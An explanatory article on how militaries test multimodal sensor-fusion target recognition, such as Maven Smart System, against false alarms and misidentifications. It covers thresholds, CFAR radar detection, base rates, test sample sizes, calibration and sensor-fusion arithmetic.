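# How militaries test and certify multimodal sensor-fusion AI against false detections

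## What sensor-fusion AI does and what counts as a false detection

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of what is present in a place. Armed forces have done this for decades, at first mostly with radar. Over roughly the last ten years, machine learning has taken over much of the preceding step, finding objects in the data. Developers train a model on many labelled examples instead of writing rules for it. The model then searches new data for objects of military interest and classifies each one, for example as a truck, tank or missile launcher. Militaries call this automatic target recognition. Each kind of sensor data (radar, infrared, optical imagery, intercepted signals) is a modality, and a system that uses more than one is multimodal.

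A false detection by a sensor-fusion system is either a false alarm, in which the system reports a target where there is none, or a misidentification, in which it puts a real object in the wrong class. Either error can begin at several points between the sensor and the person who acts on the result.

### From a sensor return to an analyst's screen

Suppose a military truck is parked beside a treeline when a radar satellite passes overhead. The satellite sends out microwave pulses and records the echoes. Metal panels that meet at right angles return a strong echo, grass returns a weak one, and tree trunks return one in between. A processor turns the echoes into an image. At half a metre per pixel, a truck seven metres long and two and a half metres wide covers about 14 by 5 pixels, or 70 in total. An image covering a square ten kilometres on a side has 400 million pixels.

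A detection model then searches the image. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* describes the usual kind, a convolutional neural network, which detects small local patterns such as edges and corners and combines them into larger shapes. The model produces a list of boxes, each with a score between 0 and 1. The truck might score 0.7, but so might a stack of wet logs. Developers or operators set a threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. The remaining boxes are candidate detections.

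The same model, or a second one, then assigns a class label by dividing its score among a fixed list of classes, such as 0.6 for truck, 0.3 for launcher and 0.1 for everything else. If the software passes on only the top label, it drops the fairly serious possibility that the object is a launcher. The model will also give a listed label to an object that isn't on the list, such as a combine harvester, unless the designers included an "unknown" option.

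Ten minutes later a drone's infrared camera picks up a warm object 40 metres from the first position, and a signals receiver places a military radio somewhere in the same square kilometre. To judge whether the three reports concern one object, fusion software typically works out where the truck could have driven in ten minutes and accepts reports that fall inside that area. It then merges the positions, giving more weight to the more precise sensor, and revises its estimate of the object's class. The result is a track, a running record of one object's position, movement and likely class. Some systems instead combine the raw data before any detection takes place. A wrong match produces an error that no single sensor made. If the radio belongs to a command vehicle 500 metres away, the software can label a farmer's truck as military.

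Finally, the track reaches a person. In Maven Smart System, the main US platform for this work, computer-vision models find and label potential targets in satellite or drone video, and each appears in a yellow box on the user's screen, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. From the same screen, a user can select a detected target, compare the aircraft or weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack. Analysts are responsible for checking the labels, which is important because little else in the software prevents a mistaken label from leading to a strike order.

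### What the sensors see and miss

| Sensor | What it measures | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Echoes of radio pulses, giving distance and speed | Covers wide areas in most weather and picks out moving vehicles | Parked vehicles blend into the ground; little information about type |
| Synthetic-aperture radar | Echoes gathered along a flight path and combined into an image | Detailed images at night and through cloud | Objects look different from each angle; moving ones smear or shift; leaves can hide them |
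| Infrared | Heat | Works in the dark and shows running engines | Cloud and fog block it; a vehicle at ground temperature fades from view |
| Optical | Reflected visible light | Fine detail, colour and markings | Darkness, cloud, smoke and camouflage |
| Signals | Radio and radar transmissions | Can reveal the type of transmitter, even one out of sight | Nothing from a silent object; often only a rough location |

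Clutter is anything in a scene that returns a signal without being a target, and it differs by sensor. Logs and fence posts clutter a radar image but cause little clutter for a heat camera on a cold night, while sun-warmed rocks do the reverse. This is the basic reason for using more than one modality. The U.S. Coast Guard has a simple multi-sensor system at sea, consisting of uncrewed sailing vessels that carry radar, optical cameras and infrared cameras and send their data to command centres by satellite. Sentry, a commercial monitoring product from the satellite company Maxar, is far more complex. Defense One (2025) reported that it combines high-resolution imagery with other intelligence sources and can direct several satellite constellations to look at the same place.

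### Detection, classification and identification

Detection establishes that something of interest is present. Classification determines what kind of object it is, such as a truck, tank or launcher. Identification determines the exact model or the individual object, and who it belongs to. A camera alone may be enough for detection and classification, but determining whether a truck belongs to an army, an aid agency or a farmer often depends on information from outside the image.

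The vocabulary is loose in practice. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces US intelligence from imagery and maps, writes in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that its models "detect, identify, characterize, extract, and attribute" objects. A few lines later, it compares them with humans on "detection, classification, and tracking". A claim that a system "identifies" 90% of vehicles could therefore mean that it tells trucks from tanks, or only that it tells vehicles from rocks. "Misidentification" usually covers errors about an object's class as well as its owner.

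In the treeline example, a false alarm means the model reports a truck where there are only wet logs. A misidentification means the truck is real but carries drainage pipes, and the model labels it a launcher. A target can also be wrong even when the model labels it correctly. This happens when information about the target is out of date, as when the model reports a real truck but the database still links that spot to a missile unit that left two years ago. It also happens when the law protects the target, as it protects schools and hospitals in civilian use.

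The strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 appears to belong to this last group. It killed at least 157 people, most of them children, according to *USIR260228a* (2026), an assessment by the civilian-harm monitor Airwars. A preliminary US military inquiry attributed the strike to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to press reports summarised by Just Security. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote in a letter to the defence secretary that the agency's data listed the building as part of a military base. An analyst had reportedly questioned this as early as 2019, yet the school kept passing revalidation as a legitimate target. The Decoder reported that US forces had missed a note identifying the building as a school.

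Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the school strike in Iran. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former military leaders who said the compound would have come from a target list that the US had compiled over decades, whereas AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Kalinin, 2026), a Ukrainian article from September 2026 about a Bloomberg investigation, says the Pentagon used Maven, old data and satellite images, among other things. The two accounts are compatible, because a platform can put a wrong entry from an old database onto a modern map even if no model misreads an image. In a test, a model that drew a box round the school and labelled it "building" would have scored a correct detection. Better image recognition does not fix that kind of error, and a test of image recognition alone will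 not reveal it.

### Where the system sits changes how much error is tolerable

Some missiles carry a seeker, which is a sensor and small computer in the nose that together pick out the target during the final approach. The seeker has only seconds to do this, often with just one or two modalities, and in many designs nobody can correct it after launch. A person has already chosen the area, which reduces the risk by limiting the search to a small patch of ground. Within that patch, a false alarm wastes the missile at best, and a misidentification can kill the wrong people, with no analyst to check the seeker's choice first.

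Air-defence and counter-drone systems involve a different trade-off. A missed missile may destroy a ship or a power station, so crews have reason to accept a fair number of false tracks, many of them caused by birds or weather. As an object comes closer, the system has a few more seconds or minutes to check it again and drop a false track. But crews who fire at every false track run out of interceptors, and a misidentification may lead them to shoot down an airliner. Demand for this equipment is growing quickly, and on 5 November 2026 NATO (2026) opened a marketplace to speed up its members' purchases of counter-drone technology.

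An intelligence system that proposes targets to people can search whole countries, and it usually has minutes or days to do it. A single false alarm takes an analyst only a few moments to review, so developers can set a low detection threshold and let people reject the mistakes, as long as they have time to check. If the number of proposals grows faster than the number of reviewers, an error rate that was harmless in a small trial may become harmful.

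### Maven Smart System

Maven Smart System is the main fielded system that proposes targets to people. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, according to CSIS. Palantir, a data-integration company, then became the main contractor. "Maven" refers to the whole programme, including its target-recognition models. "Maven Smart System" is the software platform that displays those models' output alongside much else, and it now also includes commercial language models. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has produced computer-vision models for the programme, while Palantir integrates the platform, so a false detection can originate in one organisation's model and appear in another's software.

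The platform draws on drone video, synthetic-aperture radar, ground radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, took in 179 data sources, according to CSIS, which cites the journalist Katrina Manson. Industry sources say the number has risen a lot since. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now get them within minutes, with the detections already marked.

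Use of the Maven Smart System has grown fast. In May 2024 the plan was for thousands of users at five combatant commands, the top-level US operational headquarters (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A Pentagon official put the total at about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). All combatant commands now use it. Since 1 October the Marine Corps has offered accounts to authorised personnel at every level of its covered commands (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The Coast Guard also wants the system, according to a November report (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). Abroad, NATO has its own Task Force Maven (Forces News, *Melting the frozen middle*), and Poland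 has signed a contract for the software (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

The user count overstates how many people check detections, since the platform also handles logistics, readiness and budget data. Stanley said that Maven helped US forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran war, or about 340 a day. That total covers targets Maven helped with at any stage, including fixed sites from old lists, so it doesn't show how many began as AI detections. Most public measures concern speed and staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Public figures on accuracy are scarcer, but Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven was less accurate than human analysts.

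### The words for testing and approval

Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its design requirements while engineers are still building it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends involving test teams from the beginning, because developers keep changing their models.

Operational testing measures whether typical users can do the mission with the system in realistic conditions. US law, as published by GovInfo, defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" and the evaluation of the results. For AI, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to evaluate the model together with the rest of the system and its operators.

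Certification is a formal statement by a responsible authority that a system meets a particular standard, for example for safety.

Accreditation is an official finding that a model, or the process that produced it, is fit for a stated use. Accreditation to find vehicles in satellite images of open desert, for example, would not cover the same model when it runs on drone video of a forest. NGA has launched a pilot programme to accredit computer-vision models for imagery.

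## How false alarms are measured

A model can be accredited for a stated use only if someone knows how often it is wrong in that use. Testers can measure its false alarm rate only after they pick a threshold and decide what to count. Either choice can change the rate many times over, even if the model stays the same.

### The threshold and the trade-off curve

At a threshold of 0.6, the software in the treeline example reports both the truck and the wet logs, and at 0.8 it reports neither. Lowering the threshold raises both the probability of detection and the false-alarm rate, so the setting determines whether the user gets more missed targets or more false alarms.

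Radar engineers treat each decision as a choice between two hypotheses. Either the receiver has picked up only clutter, or it has also picked up an echo from a target. The likelihood ratio of a measurement is its probability with a target present divided by its probability without one. An echo strength that occurs 50 times as often with a target as without one has a ratio of 50. The likelihood-ratio test reports a target whenever the ratio exceeds a threshold.

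The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no test finds more targets at the same false-alarm probability than one that accepts the measurement values with the highest likelihood ratios. Accepting a value as a target raises the probabilities of both detection and false alarm. The likelihood ratio is the first increase divided by the second, so accepting the highest ratios first gives the most detections for the false alarms permitted. Detectors of this kind interest radar engineers most, according to Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, but deriving them requires a statistical model of both the clutter and the target.

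In the simplest such model, which works for many older radars, clutter power follows an exponential distribution, and its chance of exceeding T times its average is e^(−T). If a target adds a fluctuating echo averaging 20 times the average clutter power, the total averages 21 times the clutter average, and its chance of exceeding the same threshold is e^(−T/21).

| Threshold, in multiples of average clutter | False-alarm probability | Probability of detection |
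|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| 9.2 | 0.0001 | 0.65 |
| 13.8 | 0.000001 | 0.52 |

The curve through all such pairs is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. A better detector has a higher curve. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), a review, describes the ROC curve as the standard tool for evaluating the older, hand-designed infrared methods. Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the area under it, which is a poor guide for military search. False-alarm probabilities below 0.001 cover only a thousandth of the horizontal axis, so a detector can score well on total area and still be useless at the only false-alarm rates where anyone would operate it.

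In practice, designers don't start with a model of the clutter. Xu, Tang and Bai (2026), in *Data-Driven Likelihood-Ratio Construction for Radar Detection via Bernstein Induction Operators*, estimated the clutter distribution from recordings without targets and then calculated how an added echo would change it. In some kinds of clutter, the likelihood ratio did not rise steadily with the strength of the echo. This makes sense for a weak target in spiky clutter, where a very strong return is more likely to be a spike than the target. To set a threshold for a false-alarm probability of 0.001 in simulated clutter, they ran 50,000 clutter-only sequences, of which about 50 should exceed the threshold.

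They also added artificial target echoes to real sea clutter and tested detectors at a nominal false-alarm probability of 0.005. For steady targets a quarter as strong as the clutter, their detector, which used a better clutter model, found 18.0% of them. Detectors built on two standard clutter models found 16.7% and 13.0%.

### Pixels, images, square kilometres and hours

In a hypothetical example, airborne camera A takes sharp images of small areas, and airborne camera B takes coarse images of large areas ten times as often.

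| | Camera A | Camera B |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels per image | 4 million | 1 million |
| Ground per image | 1 km² | 4 km² |
| Images per hour | 60 | 600 |
| False alarms per million pixels | **0.5** | 1 |
| False alarms per image | 2 | **1** |
| False alarms per km² | 2 | **0.25** |
| False alarms per hour | **120** | 600 |

Camera A has fewer false alarms per pixel and per hour, while camera B has fewer per image and per square kilometre. A supplier could truthfully advertise either as having the lower false-alarm rate. The rate per square kilometre matters most to a commander who needs to search a province once. The rate per hour determines how many analysts the unit needs. Rates per pixel are convenient for developers, but they don't correspond to anything a user experiences.

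Radar papers usually count false alarms per resolution cell, a small interval of distance and speed. A low rate per cell can still produce an unmanageable number of false alarms per hour. *Neural Network-Based Multi-Target Detection within Correlated Heavy-Tailed Clutter* (2022) uses frames of 32 distance intervals by 63 speed intervals, or 2,016 cells, and each frame takes 64 milliseconds to collect. At a false-alarm probability of 0.0001 per cell, such a radar would produce about 0.2 false alarms per frame, or about 3 per second and roughly 11,000 per hour if it ran continuously. Tracking software would remove many of them, because random peaks rarely line up into a plausible path.

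Infrared research usually calculates the false-alarm rate by dividing the total area of all false targets by the total image area. One false target of 100 pixels therefore counts as much as 100 false targets of one pixel each, although an analyst would have to check one report in the first case and 100 in the second. The review of infrared methods also lists false alarms per frame, which counts events regardless of their size.

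### The infrared metrics study

The number of false alarms also depends on the rule for matching reports to real targets. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection*, Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) retrained 14 recent neural networks under identical settings and tested them on three public data sets. The usual rule accepts a report if its centre lies within three pixels of the centre of a real target. A network that marks only one end of a ship can fail this rule, which counts as both a missed ship and a false alarm. Their replacement rule first accepts any report whose shared area with a target is at least half of the combined area. It then applies the three-pixel rule to the remaining reports and targets.

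The new rule alone cut the false-alarm rate of MSHNet, the network with the lowest rate on the data set IRSTD1k, by a third, from 11.5 to 7.7 per million pixels. The network outputs were the same. Some rankings also changed. AGPCNet had a lower rate than SCTransNet under the old rule (15.4 against 16.8) but a higher one under the new rule (11.9 against 10.5).

These rates are also hard to picture. The networks processed images of 256 by 256 pixels, so 11.5 false pixels per million comes to about three quarters of a false pixel per image. That could mean one ten-pixel false target in every 13 images, or three single-pixel false targets in every four images.

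Pang and colleagues also proposed a combined score, which multiplies a measure of how well a network finds targets by a measure of how well it outlines the targets it has found. MSHNet led on several of the usual metrics, but DNANet had a slightly higher combined score (0.557 against 0.549). DNANet's lead came entirely from its outlines, and MSHNet still scored higher on finding targets (0.845 against 0.832). The target-finding score is probably more relevant to false detections, since an analyst can work with an imprecise outline. The breakdown of errors is more useful still. False reports triggered by the background accounted for about 10 percentage points of MSHNet's error in finding targets, and missed targets for about 6.

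The comparison is still limited because all 14 networks ran at a score threshold of 0.5, which gives only one point on each network's trade-off curve between detections and false alarms. DNANet found 91.2% of the targets with 13.9 false alarms per million pixels, while another network, ABC, found 91.6% with 16.8. Those figures don't show which network would find more targets at the same false-alarm rate.

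### Keeping the rate constant as the clutter changes

A fixed threshold fails as soon as the wind picks up. If rougher water returns twice the power, the radar needs twice the threshold to keep the same false-alarm rate. Since the 1960s radars have handled this with constant-false-alarm-rate detection, which sets the threshold separately for each cell. The procedure, as Weinberg (2017), in *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors*, describes it, goes as follows:

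1. Take one cell as the cell under test.
2. Skip a few guard cells on either side, in case a large target spills into them.
3. Measure the power in N reference cells beyond the guard cells.
4. Combine these measurements into an estimate of the local clutter. The most common version, cell averaging, takes their mean.
5. Multiply the estimate by a fixed number. If the cell under test exceeds the result, report a target.
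6. Move one cell along and repeat.

For cell averaging in exponential clutter, the multiplier has an exact formula. Call the sum of the reference cells S and set the threshold at τ times S. The chance that clutter alone exceeds this threshold is e^(−τS), with power measured in units of the average. Each of the N independent reference cells contributes a factor of 1/(1 + τ) once one averages over its possible values, so the false-alarm probability is Pfa = (1 + τ)^(−N). Solving for τ, and multiplying by N because the detector uses the mean instead of the sum, gives

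multiplier = N × (Pfa^(−1/N) − 1)

With N = 16 and Pfa = 0.0001, Pfa^(−1/16) is 10^0.25, or 1.778. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by 16 gives about 12.5. The false-alarm rate stays constant when the clutter grows stronger or weaker because the formula does not include the average clutter power.

If the average were known exactly, a multiplier of 9.2 would be enough. The rest is a safety margin for error in estimating it from only 16 cells. Using 9.2 anyway would give a false-alarm probability of about 0.0007, seven times the intended one. The margin lowers the probability of detection, from 65% to 56% for the target in the first table. More reference cells reduce this loss. *Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array* (2025) uses 56, which would lower the multiplier to 10.0 for the same false-alarm rate. But a longer window is also more likely to include something that doesn't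 belong in the average.

Suppose the 16 reference cells straddle a shoreline, with eight on calm water and eight on land that returns ten times the power. If the cell under test is on land, the water cells lower the average, and the false-alarm probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0055. If it is on water, the land cells raise the threshold far too high. False alarms almost disappear, but the radar now detects the target from the first table only 6% of the time. Weinberg found the same dip and then jump in false alarms in simulations with 32 cells.

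A second target among the reference cells also raises the threshold and can hide the first. One remedy is to rank the reference cells and use, for example, the second-highest value instead of the mean. Another, described in *CT-CFAR A Robust CFAR Detector Based on CLEAN and Truncated Statistics* (2025), is to discard the strongest samples, estimate the clutter from the rest, and repeat until the estimate settles.

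### What heavy-tailed clutter does to the promised rate

The exponential model suited radars with large cells, in which many small reflections add up. In a modern high-resolution radar, one breaking wave can produce most of a cell's return. Returns far above the average then become much more common, and engineers call such clutter heavy-tailed. Averaging over neighbouring cells can correct for stronger clutter, but not for a change in the shape of its distribution.

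If clutter follows a Pareto distribution, a standard heavy-tailed model, the chance that it exceeds t times its average is (1 + t/(a − 1))^(−a), where a smaller a means a heavier tail. For a = 4, clutter exceeds 12.5 times its average with a probability of about 0.0014. That is 14 times the intended 0.0001 even if the 16 reference cells give exactly the right average, and errors in the average raise it further. Restoring the intended rate requires a threshold of 27 times the average, compared with 9.2 for exponential clutter. The target from the first table would exceed the higher threshold only about 28% of the time.

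Measurements at sea suggest that these numbers are realistic. In *Radar Detection Performance in Medium Grazing Angle X-band Sea-clutter*, Rosenberg and Bocquet (2015) used 12 days of recordings from an Australian airborne radar. For one typical case, looking upwind over moderate waves with horizontally polarised signals, they used a = 4.1. They compared the Pareto model, which fitted their recordings very well, with the K-distribution, a popular model with a lighter tail. At a false-alarm probability of 0.00001, the K-distribution set the threshold about 5 decibels too low for horizontal polarisation, which is a factor of three in power. For vertical polarisation there was almost no difference. The choice of model therefore matters much more for some radar settings than for others, and a test in one polarisation reveals little about the other.

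*Distribution Bounds on the Conditional ROC in a Poisson Field of Interferers* (2025) considers radars surrounded by randomly placed sources of interference. A detection threshold that gives the right false-alarm probability on average across all possible layouts of these sources can give the wrong one for the layout around a particular radar. The paper recommends that designers specify a range within which the false-alarm rate should stay with a stated confidence.

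No formula gives the multiplier for a neural network, so developers set the threshold by experiment. In *Complex VAE with Heavy-Tailed Likelihood for Radar Target Detection in Sea Clutter*, Bai, Tang and Xu (2026) trained a network to reproduce clutter without targets and used its reproduction error as the score. They ran it on more clutter-only data and set the threshold at the score that 1% of samples exceeded. The false-alarm rate stayed near 1% on a separate recording, but according to the time stamps in the file names, the two recordings began 22 seconds apart. The result shows that the method works on the same sea on the same morning, but not whether the threshold would hold in different weather or terrain.

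### Why most reports can be false when the rate is low

Precision, the share of reports that are real, depends on how common targets are. Suppose a system examines a million candidate locations, of which 10 hold a target. Its probability of detection is 0.9 and its false-alarm probability is 0.0001. It reports 9 real targets and about 100 false ones, so its precision is only about 8% (9 out of 109), even though it correctly rejects 99.99% of empty locations.

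In general, if a share q of the locations holds a target,

precision = q × Pd / (q × Pd + (1 − q) × Pfa)

where Pd is the probability of detection. With 1,000 targets among the million locations, the same system would have a precision of 90%. With a single target, precision would be below 1%. When targets are rare, finding more of them barely helps. Raising the probability of detection from 0.9 to a perfect 1.0 lifts precision in the original example from 8% to 9%. Reaching 90% would require a false-alarm probability of about 0.000001, a hundred times lower, or a second source of evidence that rejects most of the false reports.

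Targets are usually far more common in test sets than in the real world, because developers learn little about missed targets from recordings of empty terrain. The simulated test set in *Neural Network-Based Multi-Target Detection within Correlated Heavy-Tailed Clutter* has 4,000 frames with four targets each and 2,000 frames with none. On that mix, a detector with the error rates from the example would achieve a precision of about 92%. Such a test set is suitable for measuring Pd and Pfa, which stay the same in a place with fewer targets if the targets and the clutter look the same. Precision falls when there are fewer targets, so a contractor's claim that "92% of detections are correct" is meaningless without the number of targets per location in the test.

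### How much testing a low rate demands

If a system completes n independent trials on empty scenes without a false alarm, testers can be 95% confident that its false-alarm probability is below about 3/n. A system with false-alarm probability p has a (1 − p)^n chance, or roughly e^(−np), of completing all n trials without one, and that chance falls to 5% when np reaches 3. Showing a rate below 0.0001 therefore takes about 30,000 clean trials, and showing the 0.000001 that would bring precision to 90% in the search example takes about three million. Similarly, if a requirement allows one false alarm per 100 hours, testers need about 300 hours without one.

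A single false alarm raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the test would need about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000. A system that only just meets the requirement will almost certainly fail. Even with a true rate of 0.00005, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a false alarm. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. Developers therefore need a system much better than the requirement, or a test plan that allows a few false alarms in a larger number of trials.

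Simulation makes it practical to run many trials. *One-Bit Coherent Distributed Radar Detection in Clutter via Velocity-Plane Search* (2026) checks a threshold designed for a false-alarm probability of 0.00001 with 20 million simulated trials. The design rate would have produced about 200 false alarms, but the simulation produced 150. This puts the actual rate between 6.4 and 8.8 per million with 95% confidence, so the threshold was slightly stricter than necessary. However, a simulation tests the detector only against the clutter its programmers thought to include.

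Field recordings contain clutter that nobody anticipated, but their frames are not independent. A drone camera recording at 30 frames per second collects 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes. If each stretch of ground stays in view for ten seconds, the flight covers only about 100 separate stretches, with 300 frames of each. A model that mistakes a certain rock for a vehicle will probably do so in most of the 300 frames. If it classifies the rock correctly in the first frame, the other 299 add little information. The effective sample size, n, is therefore closer to 100 than to 30,000, and the bound on the false-alarm rate is 3% instead of 0.01%.

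Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials in a group of m related ones as m / (1 + (m − 1)r), where r is the correlation between them. For 300 frames, this gives 1.1 at a correlation of 0.9 and only about 10 even at a correlation of 0.1. The 100 stretches of ground are not fully independent either, because they share the same camera, altitude, season and sun angle. Ten short flights in different conditions usually provide more evidence than one long flight with ten times as many frames.

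Radar has the same problem on a shorter timescale. The sea surface changes little in the few milliseconds between pulses, so in one calculation by Rosenberg and Bocquet, ten pulses were equivalent to only 1.5 independent samples of the clutter. They found that ignoring this effect makes the signal strength a radar needs look several decibels lower than it is.

### What a confidence score means

A model is calibrated if its scores match how often its detections are real, so that about 70% of detections with a score near 0.7 are real targets. The way a network produces scores doesn't guarantee this, so testers sort detections into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of real targets. A plot of that share against the average score is called a reliability diagram, and a calibrated model follows the diagonal.

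Calibration is usually summarized by the expected calibration error. Detections are grouped into bins by confidence score, and the error is the average gap between the mean score in each bin and the share of its detections that are real, weighted by the number of detections in the bin. Suppose a model makes 1,000 detections. In one bin, 600 have an average score of 0.9, but only 80% are real. In the other, 400 have an average score of 0.6, and 60% are real. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. A model that gave every detection the same score, equal to the overall share of real targets, would have an error of zero, but its scores would not help distinguish real targets from false alarms. The measure also ignores missed targets, because it covers only the detections the model reported.

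A model's calibration can change without changing its trade-off curve. Halving every score, for example, would ruin the calibration but leave the detections in the same order, so the curve would stay the same. Developers can often repair calibration after training by fitting a simple correction to the scores on held-out data. The correction doesn't make the model better at telling trucks from logs, but it matters to an analyst who reads 0.9 as "almost certain" and to fusion software that treats scores from several sensors as probabilities.

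Calibration also depends on how common targets are. Many developers train on data in which targets are artificially frequent, or make errors on rare targets count more, as in *Neural Network-Based Multi-Target Detection within Correlated Heavy-Tailed Clutter*. That is harmless if the score only has to pass a threshold set by experiment, as it does there, but it becomes a problem when someone reads the score as a probability. If a model is calibrated on data in which half of all locations hold a target, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 99. In the search with 10 targets among a million locations, the odds that a given location holds a target are about 1 to 100,000 before looking. Multiplying by 99 gives odds of about 1 to 1,000, so a location with a score of 0.99 has roughly a 0.1% chance of holding a target.

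## How sensors are combined and what happens when they disagree

Checking each detection against a second sensor is often cheaper than building and testing a single detector with an extremely low false-alarm rate. The second sensor helps only if the two make different mistakes and the software responds sensibly when they disagree.

### Fusing raw data, features or decisions

Suppose an aircraft points a colour camera and an infrared camera at the same field. In early fusion, software stacks the two images before detecting anything. Each pixel then holds four numbers (red, green, blue and infrared), and one network searches the combined image. This keeps faint combinations of clues, such as a straight edge that is also slightly warm. But all four numbers have to describe the same point on the ground, so the software must first stretch one image to fit the other, which blurs detail. Early fusion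 also makes it hard to tell which camera a detection came from.

In mid-level fusion, a separate network converts each image into features, which are grids of numbers that mark things like edges, textures and warm patches. The software joins these grids, and further layers search the result. This lets the sensors differ in resolution and format, but any detail that the first networks failed to encode is lost. Venkatachalam, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection*, point out that early and mid-level methods lead on clear-weather driving benchmarks, but that one corrupted sensor compromises the shared features. Developers then often have to retrain the whole network.

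In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software combines the detectors' lists of boxes and scores. Engineers can test or replace each detector separately and can see from the record which sensor reported what. However, the software cannot use anything that scored below a detector's threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and a truck scores 0.4 in both images, both detectors drop it, even though the two weak indications together might have been enough to detect it.

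### Lining up the images and matching the reports

At all three levels, the software has to identify which parts of the data belong to the same object. Time differences alone can cause it to fail at this. A truck driving at 15 metres per second covers 7.5 metres in half a second, which is more than its own length, so two images taken half a second apart show it in places that don't overlap.

Even cameras mounted together often show the same object in different positions. Raghavan, Rao and Sethu Selvi (2026), in *AVID*, studied 32,040 pairs of visible and infrared frames from 115 surveillance videos of distant birds and drones. About two thirds of the objects were only 8 to 16 pixels across. For a sample of 300 pairs, the researchers searched for the shift that best aligned the two frames. To the nearest pixel, 46% needed no shift, but 32% needed more than five pixels. Among the 264 pairs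 with matching annotations, the shift exceeded the width of a typical target in 16%. Some shifts may have been larger than measured, because the search stopped at 12 pixels in each direction.

Raghavan and colleagues also tested how much a shift between the infrared and visible images matters, using simple statistical features of each object to separate birds from drones. Adding infrared to visible features cut an upper bound on the error from 0.148 to 0.037. When they moved the infrared patches by up to 12 pixels along each axis, the bound rose only to 0.054, so 84% of the benefit remained. However, the researchers supplied the location of every object in both images, so the experiment skipped the matching step. Much of the benefit also came from giving the combined version twice as many features. With the same total number of features, in the most common size class, the bound was 0.140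 for the two cameras combined and 0.148 for the visible camera alone.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, used three cameras on a drone to find small camouflaged vehicles. To match detections, their software converts the boxes from each camera to a common set of coordinates, enlarges the small ones by the expected alignment error, and looks for overlaps. Without the enlargement, precision fell from 0.90 to 0.38 and the probability of detection from 0.70 to 0.39, with the same cameras and detectors. However, enlarging the boxes would make a match with the wrong neighbour more likely in a column of closely parked vehicles.

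Matching errors can create targets that no sensor reported. If the software fails to match two reports of one truck, the screen shows two trucks. If it merges reports of two vehicles, the screen shows only one. Receivers that measure only the direction of a radio signal can also produce ghosts, which are points where direction lines cross but there is no radio. With two receivers and two radios, the four lines can cross at four points, two of which are ghosts. Ten radios can produce 100 crossings, 90 of them ghosts, until a third receiver or other information rules the ghosts out.

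Testers therefore need to score the fused picture as well as each detector. For American air defence, the SIAP System Engineering Task Force's *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003) defines eight measures, including the completeness, clarity and continuity of the picture and the correctness of its identifications. The task force placed them between engineering measures, such as how well a system correlates reports, and battle outcomes, such as fratricide.

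### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose two detectors each have a detection probability of 0.9 and a false-alarm probability of 0.01 per location, and their errors are independent. If both must report a target, the pair's detection probability is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and its false-alarm probability is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If a report from either one is enough, the pair misses a target only when both miss it, so its detection probability is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99, but its false-alarm probability is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.02.

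Now suppose that a tenth of each detector's false alarms share a cause, such as metal roofs that reflect radar strongly and heat up in the sun. These shared false alarms occur in both detectors at once, with a probability of 0.001. Each detector's other false alarms have a probability of 0.009, so they coincide by chance with a probability of about 0.00008. The joint rate is therefore about 0.0011, or eleven times the rate for independent errors.

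| Rule | Probability of detection | False-alarm probability, independent errors | False-alarm probability, one tenth shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Both must agree | 0.81 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| Either is enough | 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| Two out of three must agree | 0.97 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |

Even if developers removed all the other false alarms, the shared ones would keep the joint rate at 0.001. In a search of a million locations with 10 targets, requiring both sensors to agree would leave about 8 real targets among 100 false alarms if errors were independent, but among nearly 1,100 if a tenth were shared.

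Sensors can also miss a target for the same reason. Thick cloud, for instance, blocks both visible light and infrared. If a tenth of the misses in the example are common to both detectors, the chance that both miss a target rises from 0.01 to 0.018, so a second sensor prevents fewer misses than it would if the misses were independent.

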